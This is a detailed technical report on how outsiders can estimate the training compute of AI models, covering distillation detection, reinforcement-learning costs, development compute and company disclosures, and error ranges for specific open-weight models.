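Comparing two models' weights doesn't help identify a student's teacher, because the student can start from its own random weights and learn only from the teacher's outputs. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead use an image classifier's weights to train a generator that produces images the classifier labels with confidence. They then show these images to each candidate teacher and choose the one that responds most like the student. This worked much better than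 earlier methods for image classifiers, as did a variant for image generators, but they didn't test it on language models.

*Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that neither the similarity between two language models' outputs nor the probability a candidate teacher gives to the student's text is enough to identify the teacher. Epoch AI describes another approach, which arranges models into a family tree by the words and phrases they overuse. One such tree could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give it.

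Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, had more success by comparing the student with an earlier checkpoint of the same model or model family. For each text that a candidate teacher writes, they calculate

score = loss of the earlier checkpoint − loss of the student

The likely teacher is the candidate with the highest average score, because its texts have become the most predictable to the student. The researchers trained 24 students and kept the 19 that improved. The method picked the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19. It also picked R1 out of ten candidates for seven published models known to be distilled from R1.

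It was harder to tell whether any of the candidates had taught a model at all. A threshold chosen on the researchers' own students was right for 85.5% of those students but only 53.6% of the published models, which is close to chance. Recalibrating it on other students of R1 raised the latter figure to 26 out of 28. The test detected only one of the seven students taught by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, they could no longer identify R1 as the teacher of any of the published models. This is a serious limitation because many closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning.

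Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on models with unknown histories. It ranked R1 as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and ranked OpenAI's o1 and an earlier version of QwQ among the most likely teachers of R1. The results for OpenAI's gpt-oss models were hard to interpret because there was no suitable earlier checkpoint. The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, call these findings preliminary, partly because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

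Correctly identifying the teacher does little to narrow the compute estimate. In one experiment, the teacher was identifiable after the student had trained on 32 examples. A positive result could therefore mean that the student trained on anywhere from tens of thousands to a few trillion tokens of teacher text.

Other detection methods need more preparation. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) trains two sets of comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning and one only on reference answers, and checks which set the suspect model resembles. In a small test with one teacher, this method caught every distilled model at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

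A company can also watermark its model by making it use certain words slightly more often, in a secret pattern. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a student trained on 40,000 watermarked texts learned the pattern. The researchers detected it in 79–81% of the student's texts, depending on the teacher, and falsely detected it in about 1% of texts from students whose teacher had no watermark. *Watermark Basins* (2026) lists what weakens such a test, including fine-tuning the student further and rewriting the teacher's text before training. Only the teacher's owner, or someone the owner trusts with the pattern, can run the test.

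## How much compute does reinforcement learning add, and does it leave a trace?

After pretraining, many developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and training makes its better attempts more likely. The model writes this training text itself, so the pretraining token count doesn't include it. DeepSeek's budget for all of post-training rose from about 0.2% of its pretraining budget in late 2024 to more than 10% a year later. An outsider can't determine such a budget from the weights, because a long run may change no more of them than a short one.

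### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3. In each step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers, called rollouts, to each. A program scored the rollouts, for example by comparing a final answer with the correct one or by running code against tests. The training program then compared each score with the average for the same question and adjusted the weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

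Writing tasks have no single correct answer, so DeepSeek later used reward models (networks that learn to score answers) for these tasks. Many developers also run a reference model, an earlier copy of the model being trained, and penalise the new version for differing too much from it.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. At 512 rollouts per step, that makes 5.3 million rollouts.

### The cost per token

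Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) therefore counts 8N per rollout token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds 2N for a reference model, which also has to process every rollout, and arrives at 10N. In general,

C ≈ 2N × tokens generated + 2M × tokens scored + 6N × tokens trained on

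where M is the combined number of active parameters in the reference and reward models. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the total into generation, scoring and updates in much the same way. Simple checks, such as matching an answer, use no neural network and add practically nothing. A reward model can be expensive, however. DeepSeek's model for scoring helpfulness had the same architecture as R1, so it added about 2N for every token it read.

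The amount of compute also depends on the algorithm. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to predict the reward. This network is usually about as large as the main model, so training it adds at least another 6N per token. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, replaces this network with the average score of the 16 answers.

Developers may also discard rollouts, for example when all 16 answers to a question get the same score, because then none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. If the developer keeps a share k of the generated tokens, each token used for training takes 6N + 2N/k FLOPs, which is 8N if the developer keeps everything and 26N if it keeps a tenth.

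By the 6ND rule, pretraining a model with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6×10^24 FLOP. The table shows how much compute reinforcement learning adds for this model at 8N FLOP per token.

| Rollout tokens | Added compute (FLOP) | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | 3.2×10^22 | 0.9% |
| 10^12 | 3.2×10^23 | 9% |
| 10^13 | 3.2×10^24 | 89% |

Including a reference model raises the last row to 4.0×10^24 FLOP, more than pretraining. If the developer trained on 10^13 tokens after discarding nine tenths of what the model generated, reinforcement learning alone would take 1.04×10^25 FLOP and exceed the AI Act's threshold. All these figures leave out the compute for attention, which grows as rollouts get longer.

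### What developers have disclosed

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for all post-training, both on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. During post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills from its R1 series into V3. The 5,000 hours almost certainly exclude the reinforcement learning that produced those skills, since R1-Zero alone took 101,000 hours.

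The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., Nature, September 2025) lists 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data. R1 did not start from R1-Zero's weights, but R1-Zero generated the first versions of some of R1's training examples. R1's total is therefore 46,000 hours without R1-Zero or 147,000 with it. Either way, V3's pretraining accounts for most of the 4×10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1.

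The Chinese company MiniMax disclosed a larger run in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). It took up to three weeks on 512 H800s, which would have cost about $530,000 to rent. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, October 2025) reports a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips. Its longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. The paper also cites more than tenfold growth in reinforcement-learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

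*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the model's post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost, which could mean GPU-hours, money or FLOP. If it means FLOP and refers to V3's original pretraining, 10% is 3.3×10^23 FLOP, enough for about 0.9 trillion rollout tokens at 10N FLOP per token.

Smaller budgets remain common. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 hours on H200 chips for the reinforcement learning behind the released model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, took about 17,200 hours. All post-training for the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025) took about nine days, during which the developers ran each stage several times with different settings.

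| Model | Published | Stage | GPU-hours | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | All post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | Reinforcement learning | Up to 258,000 | Not given |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | September 2025 | Reinforcement learning | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, without R1-Zero | September 2025 | All post-training | 46,000 | 1.7% |
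| Khatri and colleagues' 8B model | October 2025 | Reinforcement learning | 100,000 | Not given |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | All post-training | Not given | Over 10% |
| Indic-first model | October 2026 | Reinforcement learning | 763 | 2% of continued pretraining |

### Why GPU-hours overstate the FLOP

All the shares in the table except V3.2's compare chip time. The corresponding shares of FLOP are probably much smaller, because chips do less computation per hour when generating rollouts than in training. A chip in training processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights from memory, but in generation it processes only one token per rollout in progress. Rollouts also differ in length, so chips may wait for the longest ones to finish. Khatri and colleagues reduced this idle time by letting some chips generate continuously while others updated the model.

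Suppose chips reach 40% of peak speed during updates and 5% during generation. If the total is 8N FLOP per token, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP but 73% of the time, and average utilisation is about 15%. Assuming 40% for all the hours would overstate the compute nearly threefold.

R1-Zero's published settings allow a rough check. DeepSeek limited rollouts to 32,768 tokens up to step 8,200 and to 65,536 afterwards. Even if every rollout had reached the limit, the model would have generated only 211 billion tokens. At 10N FLOP per token, where N is the 37 billion active parameters, that is 7.8×10^22 FLOP, or 2.4% of V3's pretraining compute. If the average rollout had 10,000 tokens, the share would be 0.6%. Khatri and colleagues describe R1-Zero's run as 3.75% of V3's pretraining compute, but that figure is a ratio of GPU-hours.

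Estimated from the same numbers, utilisation was about 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak during V3's pretraining. During R1-Zero's training, it was at most 22% before counting attention, and about 5% if rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens.

The gap looks even larger for the 8-billion-parameter model that Khatri and colleagues trained. At the study's standard settings of 768 rollouts per step and up to 14,336 generated tokens per rollout, the run's 7,400 steps would have taken at most 5×10^21 FLOP. At the GB200's 16-bit peak of about 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second, the chips could have performed 9×10^23 FLOP during the run. Utilisation was therefore under 1% at those settings, and even the largest batches and longest rollouts in the study would leave it below 4%. An outsider who assumed a typical pretraining utilisation of 40% would estimate 3.6×10^23 FLOP, half as much as Meta used to pretrain its 8-billion-parameter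 Llama 3.

### What changes between the base model and the final one

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, ignoring differences of up to 0.00001. For R1-Zero and the V3 base model, the share was 86%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged.

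The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) gives similar ranges, but it covers many of the same published models, so it adds little independent support.

The share of weights left unchanged is a poor measure of how long a model trained. Mukherjee and colleagues followed one run and found that this share fell early on, then levelled off at around 80%. R1-Zero trained for over 20 times as many steps, yet 86% of its weights were unchanged. Among the DPO-trained models they studied, one with 8 billion parameters had 81% of its weights unchanged. DPO learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers and needs no new rollouts, so it changed a larger share of the weights with far less compute than R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours.

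A high share of unchanged weights doesn't prove that a developer used reinforcement learning. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on selected answers it had written itself, about 90% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. They conclude that the share depends mainly on how closely the training text resembles what the model would already write.

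The file format may also hide some changes. In the 16-bit format BF16, neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than half that can disappear when the developer saves the file. DeepSeek used a learning rate of 0.000003 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, and an optimiser such as Adam moves a weight by roughly that much at most in each step. A weight near 0.01 would need about ten steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

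### Why a small change can take a lot of compute

The compute per token, 8N, doesn't depend on how far the weights move. Every generated token requires a pass through all the active parameters, and the update calculates a gradient for each of them, including those that end up unchanged. In the run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, about 8% of the weights received updates that cancelled out.

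Even a developer who knew in advance which weights would change would save little compute. Freezing nearly all the weights avoids only calculating their gradients, which takes 2N of the 6N for an update, so at least 6N of the 8N total remains. For LoRA training, *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* assumes a smaller saving, about 15% of the update compute.

The size of the largest weight change gives a rough minimum for the number of steps. If some weight moved by 0.001 and the learning rate never exceeded 0.000003, the run had at least about 330 steps. But movements in opposite directions cancel out, so the true number could be far higher. An outsider would also need the learning rate, the number of rollouts per step and their length to turn this minimum into FLOP.

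Test scores are no easier to convert into compute. Khatri and colleagues found that the gain from reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve:

gain = maximum gain ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C_mid is the compute at which the model reaches half the maximum gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, going from 90% to 95% of the maximum gain requires about doubling the total compute. The maximum depends on the method. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the estimated maximum pass rate from 52% to 61%, so a higher score could reflect a better method instead of a longer run.

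### When there is no suitable base model

Many published models have gone through several kinds of training since their last available base model. R1, for example, had supervised fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning. Comparing R1's weights with V3's base weights shows only the combined change, and the supervised stages probably account for much of it. The difference between V3.2 and the original V3 would also include the effect of continued pretraining on 944 billion tokens, which took about 2.1×10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule.

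Some reinforcement learning happens in models that the developer never publishes. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in six domains, including mathematics and programming, then used their outputs as training data for the final model. For *DeepSeek-V4*, it again trained specialists with reinforcement learning but replaced the final mixed stage with on-policy distillation. Even comparing the released weights with those of the right base model would not show how long the specialists had trained.

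Without a base model, an outsider can still read the number of active parameters from the published file and estimate the compute per rollout token. For the 40-billion-parameter example, reinforcement learning would need 20 trillion rollout tokens to bring the total to 10^25 FLOP. At 10,000 tokens each, that is 2 billion rollouts, nearly 400 times as many as R1-Zero's. An outsider can judge whether that is plausible for a particular developer, but the file doesn't rule it out. The file doesn't give a useful minimum for reinforcement learning compute either, because a model can learn to write long chains of reasoning from another model's outputs without any reinforcement learning of its own.

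A firm upper limit requires information about the hardware. At their 16-bit peak, MiniMax's 512 chips could have performed at most 9.2×10^23 FLOP in three weeks. At 5–20% utilisation, they would have performed 4.6×10^22 to 1.8×10^23 FLOP. Release dates are a less reliable guide to how long a run could have lasted. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after V3, but V3's post-training drew on models from the R1 series, so work on that series must have begun before V3 came out.

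## How much compute goes into experiments and failed runs?

Before training a model for release, a developer usually trains many others to choose the settings, then discards most of them. Development compute is the compute used for these experiments, for ablations (tests that change one ingredient) and for failed runs. For some recent models, it is several times the compute of the final run, and an outsider can't detect any of it in the weights.

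### Why discarded runs leave no trace

When a final run starts from random weights, as it often does, earlier experiments contribute only decisions, such as a learning rate, a data mixture or a number of layers. Suppose one developer trains 200 small models to find the best learning rate, and another guesses the same value the first time. If both then run the same program on the same data with the same random seed, they get the same weights, apart from rounding differences, so no test of those weights could show which developer used more compute.

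Comparing models can reveal reused weights, but it doesn't help here either, because none of the discarded models' weights were reused. Even a complete log of the final run would omit the experiments and failed runs. An outsider therefore needs the developer's records, or financial accounts that show what it spent on chips.

### Projects that recorded their experiments

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) collected the early evidence in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. The smaller versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained alongside the main model took 4.5×10^22 FLOP, about 14% as much as the main run. This is a minimum because it leaves out failures and other experiments. Meta, which released OPT-175B in 2022, put the project's total cost at roughly twice that of its largest run. BLOOM's final run used 37% of the project's energy. From such cases, Cottier and colleagues estimated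 that total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2.

The Allen Institute for AI has since published much more detailed accounts of its OLMo models. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 813 development runs for a series of models with up to 13 billion active parameters. The team used these runs to make training more stable, compare ways of setting the initial weights, and choose data mixtures. In some runs, they trained small models only to predict how larger ones would perform.

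Development used 41% of the project's GPU-hours (680,000 of 1.65 million) but only a third of its energy (459 megawatt-hours, compared with 913 for the final runs). The difference may mean that chips were less busy during experiments. In one final run, a chip drew over 600 watts while training and just over 100 while the system saved a checkpoint.

The share was twice as large for Olmo 3, a later family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) break down the GPU-hours by stage in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*.

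| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| DPO | 67,000 | 1,900 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 503,000 | 36,000 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning: generation | 910,000 | 80,000 | 91.3% |
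| **All stages** | **8,335,000** | **1,485,000** | **82.2%** |

Mid-training is a short stage after pretraining that uses selected, higher-quality data. Each final run on 100 billion tokens took little compute, but the team tested many data recipes before choosing one. Pretraining has the lowest development share because its final runs are long. Morrison and colleagues attribute the overall rise to the number of stages, since a project that only pretrains has one main round of experiments and theirs had at least six.

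In GPU-hours, the development share rose from 41% to 82%. The team gives the earlier share as about 50%, but this misstates the earlier result, in which development used about half as much energy as the final runs, not half of the total. The new figure leaves out 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, which the team used to generate synthetic data.

These records allow a rough conversion to FLOP. By the 6ND rule, pretraining the two models on 6 trillion tokens each took 1.4×10^24 FLOP in total, so the chips averaged about 31% of their peak speed. The development runs took 7.5×10^24 FLOP if they had the same utilisation, or 2.4×10^24 if they had 10%. An estimate based on the final models' parameter and token counts would leave out this development compute, even if both counts were exact.

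Utilisation was probably lower in development, at least for reinforcement learning, where the chips that updated the model spent about 75% of the time waiting for rollouts. Energy use is not a reliable measure of utilisation, because the chips generating rollouts drew about 600 watts each, almost as much as in pretraining, although generation usually performs far fewer operations per second.

### What company accounts show

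Few companies publish logs like these, but some have had to tell investors what they spend. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the research and development (R&D) spending of OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the estimated cost of the final runs for their released models.

The OpenAI figures come from investor documents that journalists saw in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the documents list $3 billion for training compute that year and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes this means two years, so it counts $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. If $1 billion was the full research cost for 2024, the total would be $4 billion. The figures also include projections for the last quarter.

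MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending before they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Because a company pays for training before it releases the model, Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with its releases over a period starting one quarter later. That period was January to December 2025 for MiniMax and October 2024 to September 2025 for Z.ai.

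For most of these models, they had an estimate of training compute in FLOP, which they converted into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assumed an H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining, and a price of $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour. With those values, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values to see how such uncertainties combine.

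The table adds their results to those of the projects that kept records.

| Developer or project | Measured in | Final runs' share | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Cost | About 50% | 2 |
| BLOOM | Energy | 37% | 2.7 |
| OLMo models up to 13B | GPU-hours | 59% | 1.7 |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 18% | 5.6 |
| MiniMax | Spending | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | Spending | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 9.6% | 10.4 |

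The company shares are rough, and for OpenAI most of the uncertainty concerns GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumes was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Combining all the low values and then all the high ones gives a cost range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the higher amount would be about a quarter of the R&D total.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%. This is too low because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing them. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending covers rented computing services but not its own hardware.

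Some of the spending outside final runs paid for synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released, so it isn't all development compute in the narrow sense. A dollar also buys more operations in some workloads than in others. Suppose final runs account for 10% of spending and reach 35% utilisation, while everything else reaches 15%. The final runs then account for 21% of the FLOP, so total compute is about five times that of the final runs, instead of the ten times suggested by their share of spending.

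Development compute can also grow while the final run shrinks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development overall, since OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

More accounts are becoming available as AI companies go public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Comparing R&D compute with the compute used in final runs still requires an estimate of the final runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, and provides a snapshot of the company's own allocation.

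### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

The best-known confusion between a final run and a whole project concerns DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists these costs:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

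The dollar amounts are the hours multiplied by an assumed rental price, not what DeepSeek paid. The report states that they cover only the "official training" and exclude earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. But this exclusion appears in the introduction, while the abstract gives 2.788 million hours for the model's "full training".

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many commentators treated the widely quoted figure of $6 million as the cost of building DeepSeek's models. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) object in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that this figure made the project look far cheaper than it was. As an example, they note that it excludes the training of the R1 model that DeepSeek distilled into V3.

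R1 was probably a small part of the excluded cost. At $2 per hour, the 147,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and R1 come to $294,000, or 5% of V3's total. The earlier R1 model that taught V3 may have cost more or less than that. The excluded research could be much larger. If final runs made up the same share of R&D spending at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, Z.ai or MiniMax, its $5.6 million final run would correspond to $25–58 million in total R&D spending. This is a guess based on other companies, and DeepSeek may have divided its spending quite differently.

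DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would take 57 days to supply the reported GPU-hours. Over a full year, those chips could supply 17.9 million GPU-hours, more than six times as many. DeepSeek does not explain in the report how it used the rest of that time, and some of it may have gone to serving users.

Some comparisons also confused the cost of a training run with the cost of buying the chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the final run cost only about $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy. Similarly, $5.6 million is a plausible rental cost for DeepSeek's official run, but far less than a company would need to buy the cluster and repeat the research.

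The reported hours are plausible because they imply a utilisation of about 35%, which is normal for a large run. DeepSeek also reports that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint, so the official run includes no discarded training.

### Does development compute belong to the model?

Casper and colleagues argue that a developer should count all the compute it uses to develop the final system, including discarded branches. Otherwise, a company that wants a model to look small can move work out of the final run and into activities the rules don't cover. Counting everything also gives a better idea of how much compute it took to reach a capability for the first time. Someone who looked only at the final run might conclude that any group with a few million dollars could have produced DeepSeek-V3 without prior research.

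The argument for leaving out development compute applies when a compute figure is meant to predict what a particular model can do, because including failed experiments makes that prediction worse. The two developers who chose the same learning rate have identical models, with the same abilities and risks, even though one used far more compute in development. Much of what the experiments produced is knowledge, which stays with the researchers and can spread to other companies through publications and staff.

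That knowledge should let companies behind the leaders skip some experiments. The evidence for this is weak so far. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share was similar to OpenAI's. Both Chinese companies still spent much more on other R&D than on final runs, so Epoch AI concludes that learning from competitors hadn't removed the need for costly experiments.

It is also hard to divide development compute among the models that share it. Olmo 3's 6.85 million development hours served models of two sizes, each with several variants. The final runs for the 7-billion-parameter models took 261,000 hours. Their total is still 261,000 hours if we assign them none of the development time, 1.46 million if we assign them a share proportional to their final runs, and 7.1 million if we assign them all of it. The highest figure is 27 times the lowest, and nothing about the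 models themselves determines which is right. The same problem arises across generations. DeepSeek-V2 was a released product, but it also served as an experiment for V3, because DeepSeek used it to test two main parts of V3's architecture. Training V2 took about 30% as much compute as V3's pretraining.

Casper and colleagues accept that basic research is a grey area. They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, and resources that anyone can get for free. Exempting free resources means that a developer has to count the experiments behind a method it discovers, but not those behind a method it reads about in a paper. To make such choices visible, they propose an itemised report that describes each activity, its purpose, its compute and the reasons for any exemption. A regulator could then include or exclude particular items, as the European Commission does when it leaves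 out exploratory research. Such a report would be easy to produce for Olmo 3 from the published tables, but for most other open-weight models only the developer has the records.

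## How close do outside estimates come for real open-weight models?

An outsider can usually estimate the pretraining compute of a recent large open-weight model to within a factor of about two. The number of active parameters is known exactly, and most developers of such models now train on between 15 and 45 trillion tokens. The estimate would be much worse if a developer trained on a number of tokens outside this range without saying so.

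### Epoch AI's error bands

When a developer states the training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise it estimates the compute, preferring to count operations rather than use chip time and turning to benchmark scores only as a last resort. Each entry in its database has a confidence label that represents a 90% range.

| Label | Range | An estimate of 5×10^24 FLOP could mean | Typical basis |
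|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 1.7×10^24 to 1.5×10^25 | Reported inputs, or a guess at utilisation only |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 5×10^23 to 5×10^25 | A further unknown, such as the number format |
| Speculative | Factor of about 31 | 1.6×10^23 to 1.6×10^26 | Guesses at the chips or the training time |

A "confident" estimate can be off by a factor of three in either direction, so the top of its range is nine times the bottom. If the estimate is between 3.3×10^24 and 3×10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be above or below 10^25.

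Epoch AI assigns its confidence labels based on the information available, not on measured error, so the real error can be much smaller than the label's error band. Each label also reflects whichever is least certain of the model's compute, parameter count and dataset size. An open-weight model can therefore get a low-confidence label because its token count is uncertain, even when its GPU-hours give a good compute estimate.

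### A test on thousands of models

Most developers disclose little, as Wang and colleagues found when they gathered data for their emissions estimates. Developers reported the GPU type for only 18% of the models and the training time for 3%. Of the 4,387 language model repositories the team had before removing duplicates, 9% were in the best-documented tier and 70% in the worst.

For models in the worst tier with a known parameter count N, the team used a formula in which emissions grow as N^1.45, with adjustments for the electricity grid and for fine-tuning. Two 8-billion-parameter models trained in the same country would get the same estimate even if one used 36 times as much compute as the other, as with two 8-billion-parameter models in *UberWeb*'s table. The team wanted a total for thousands of models, in which such errors can partly cancel, but the formula is unsuitable for judging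 a single model.

Wang and colleagues checked their estimates against the emissions that developers had disclosed for 292 models, after excluding 46 others whose disclosures looked unreliable. They then removed the estimates with the largest and smallest errors. Of the remaining estimates, 74% were within a factor of two of the disclosed value and 82% were within a factor of three. They estimated 8,176 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, whose developer disclosed 8,930, and 1,010 tonnes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose developer disclosed 1,900.

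The comparison with disclosed emissions is limited evidence about the accuracy of compute estimates. An emissions estimate also depends on the chips' power use and the local electricity supply, and errors in those can add to or offset an error in compute. Some developers, including Meta, calculated their disclosed emissions from GPU-hours and the chips' rated power. The researchers used the same kind of information where they had it, so their estimates for those models aren't independent of the disclosed figures.

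The team also tested how stable the estimates are, though not how accurate, by treating known information as missing and estimating again. For 90% of models, the estimate changed by at most a factor of 1.2 without the hardware details, and by at most a factor of about 2 with only minimal information.

### Four recent models

The four models below differ in what their developers disclosed. The ranges are judgements based on current practice, not statistical intervals. The estimate for gpt-oss-120b covers every stage included in OpenAI's GPU-hour count, while the others cover only pretraining.

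| Model | Known inputs | Assumed inputs | Estimate (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) | Missing fact that would narrow it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion active parameters, 2.1 million H100-hours | Utilisation of 10–50% | 1.7×10^24 | 7.5×10^23 to 3.7×10^24 | Tokens processed in each stage |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion active parameters, 33 trillion tokens | Compute for attention and an extra prediction module | 1.03×10^25 | 9.9×10^24 to 1.07×10^25 | Tokens trained at each text length |
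| Kimi K3 | 104 billion active parameters | 15.5–45 trillion tokens | 1.9×10^25 | 9.7×10^24 to 2.8×10^25 | Token count |
| Mistral Large 3 | 41 billion active parameters, 3,000 H200 chips | 15–45 trillion tokens | 6.4×10^24 | 3.7×10^24 to 1.1×10^25 | Token count |

### gpt-oss-120b: chip time without a token count

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, along with a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. OpenAI's model card gives 2.1 million H100-hours for the training run but describes the dataset only as "trillions of tokens". At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed

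2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second ≈ 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The run therefore stayed below 10^25 FLOP if OpenAI trained in 16-bit format. In 8-bit format the maximum doubles, but reaching 10^25 would still require running the chips at 67% of their peak speed, well above what large runs normally achieve.

At the usual utilisation of 30–50%, the hours correspond to 2.2×10^24 to 3.7×10^24 FLOP. Dividing by 6 × 5.1 billion gives 73 to 122 trillion tokens, far more than the 45 trillion that DeepSeek reports for V4.1-Flash. OpenAI may have used that much text, but more likely utilisation was lower or the hours include a lot of post-training.

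Thompson's (2026) public table of language models lists 30 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b. For models without a published count, Thompson starts from a typical ratio of tokens to parameters, then adjusts it using what developers have said about their chips, training time and data. Thompson treats such estimates as uncertain by at least 50% in either direction. With 30 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule gives 9.2×10^23 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of only 12%.

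Mixture-of-experts models can run that slowly because chips have to send each token to whichever chips hold its experts. Wang and colleagues cite one system in which this communication took 34% of each training step, and a test by Meta in which chips performed 160 trillion FLOP per second on a dense model and 115 trillion on a mixture of experts. In some other cases they cite, utilisation fell below 10%. They multiplied their estimates for mixture-of-experts models by 1.5 to allow for the slowdown. That correction makes sense for energy, since waiting chips still use power, but it would overstate the number of operations.

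DeepSeek-V3, however, reached about 35% utilisation with a similarly small share of its parameters active. It had seven times as many active parameters, though, which gives each chip more computation to do between exchanges of data with other chips.

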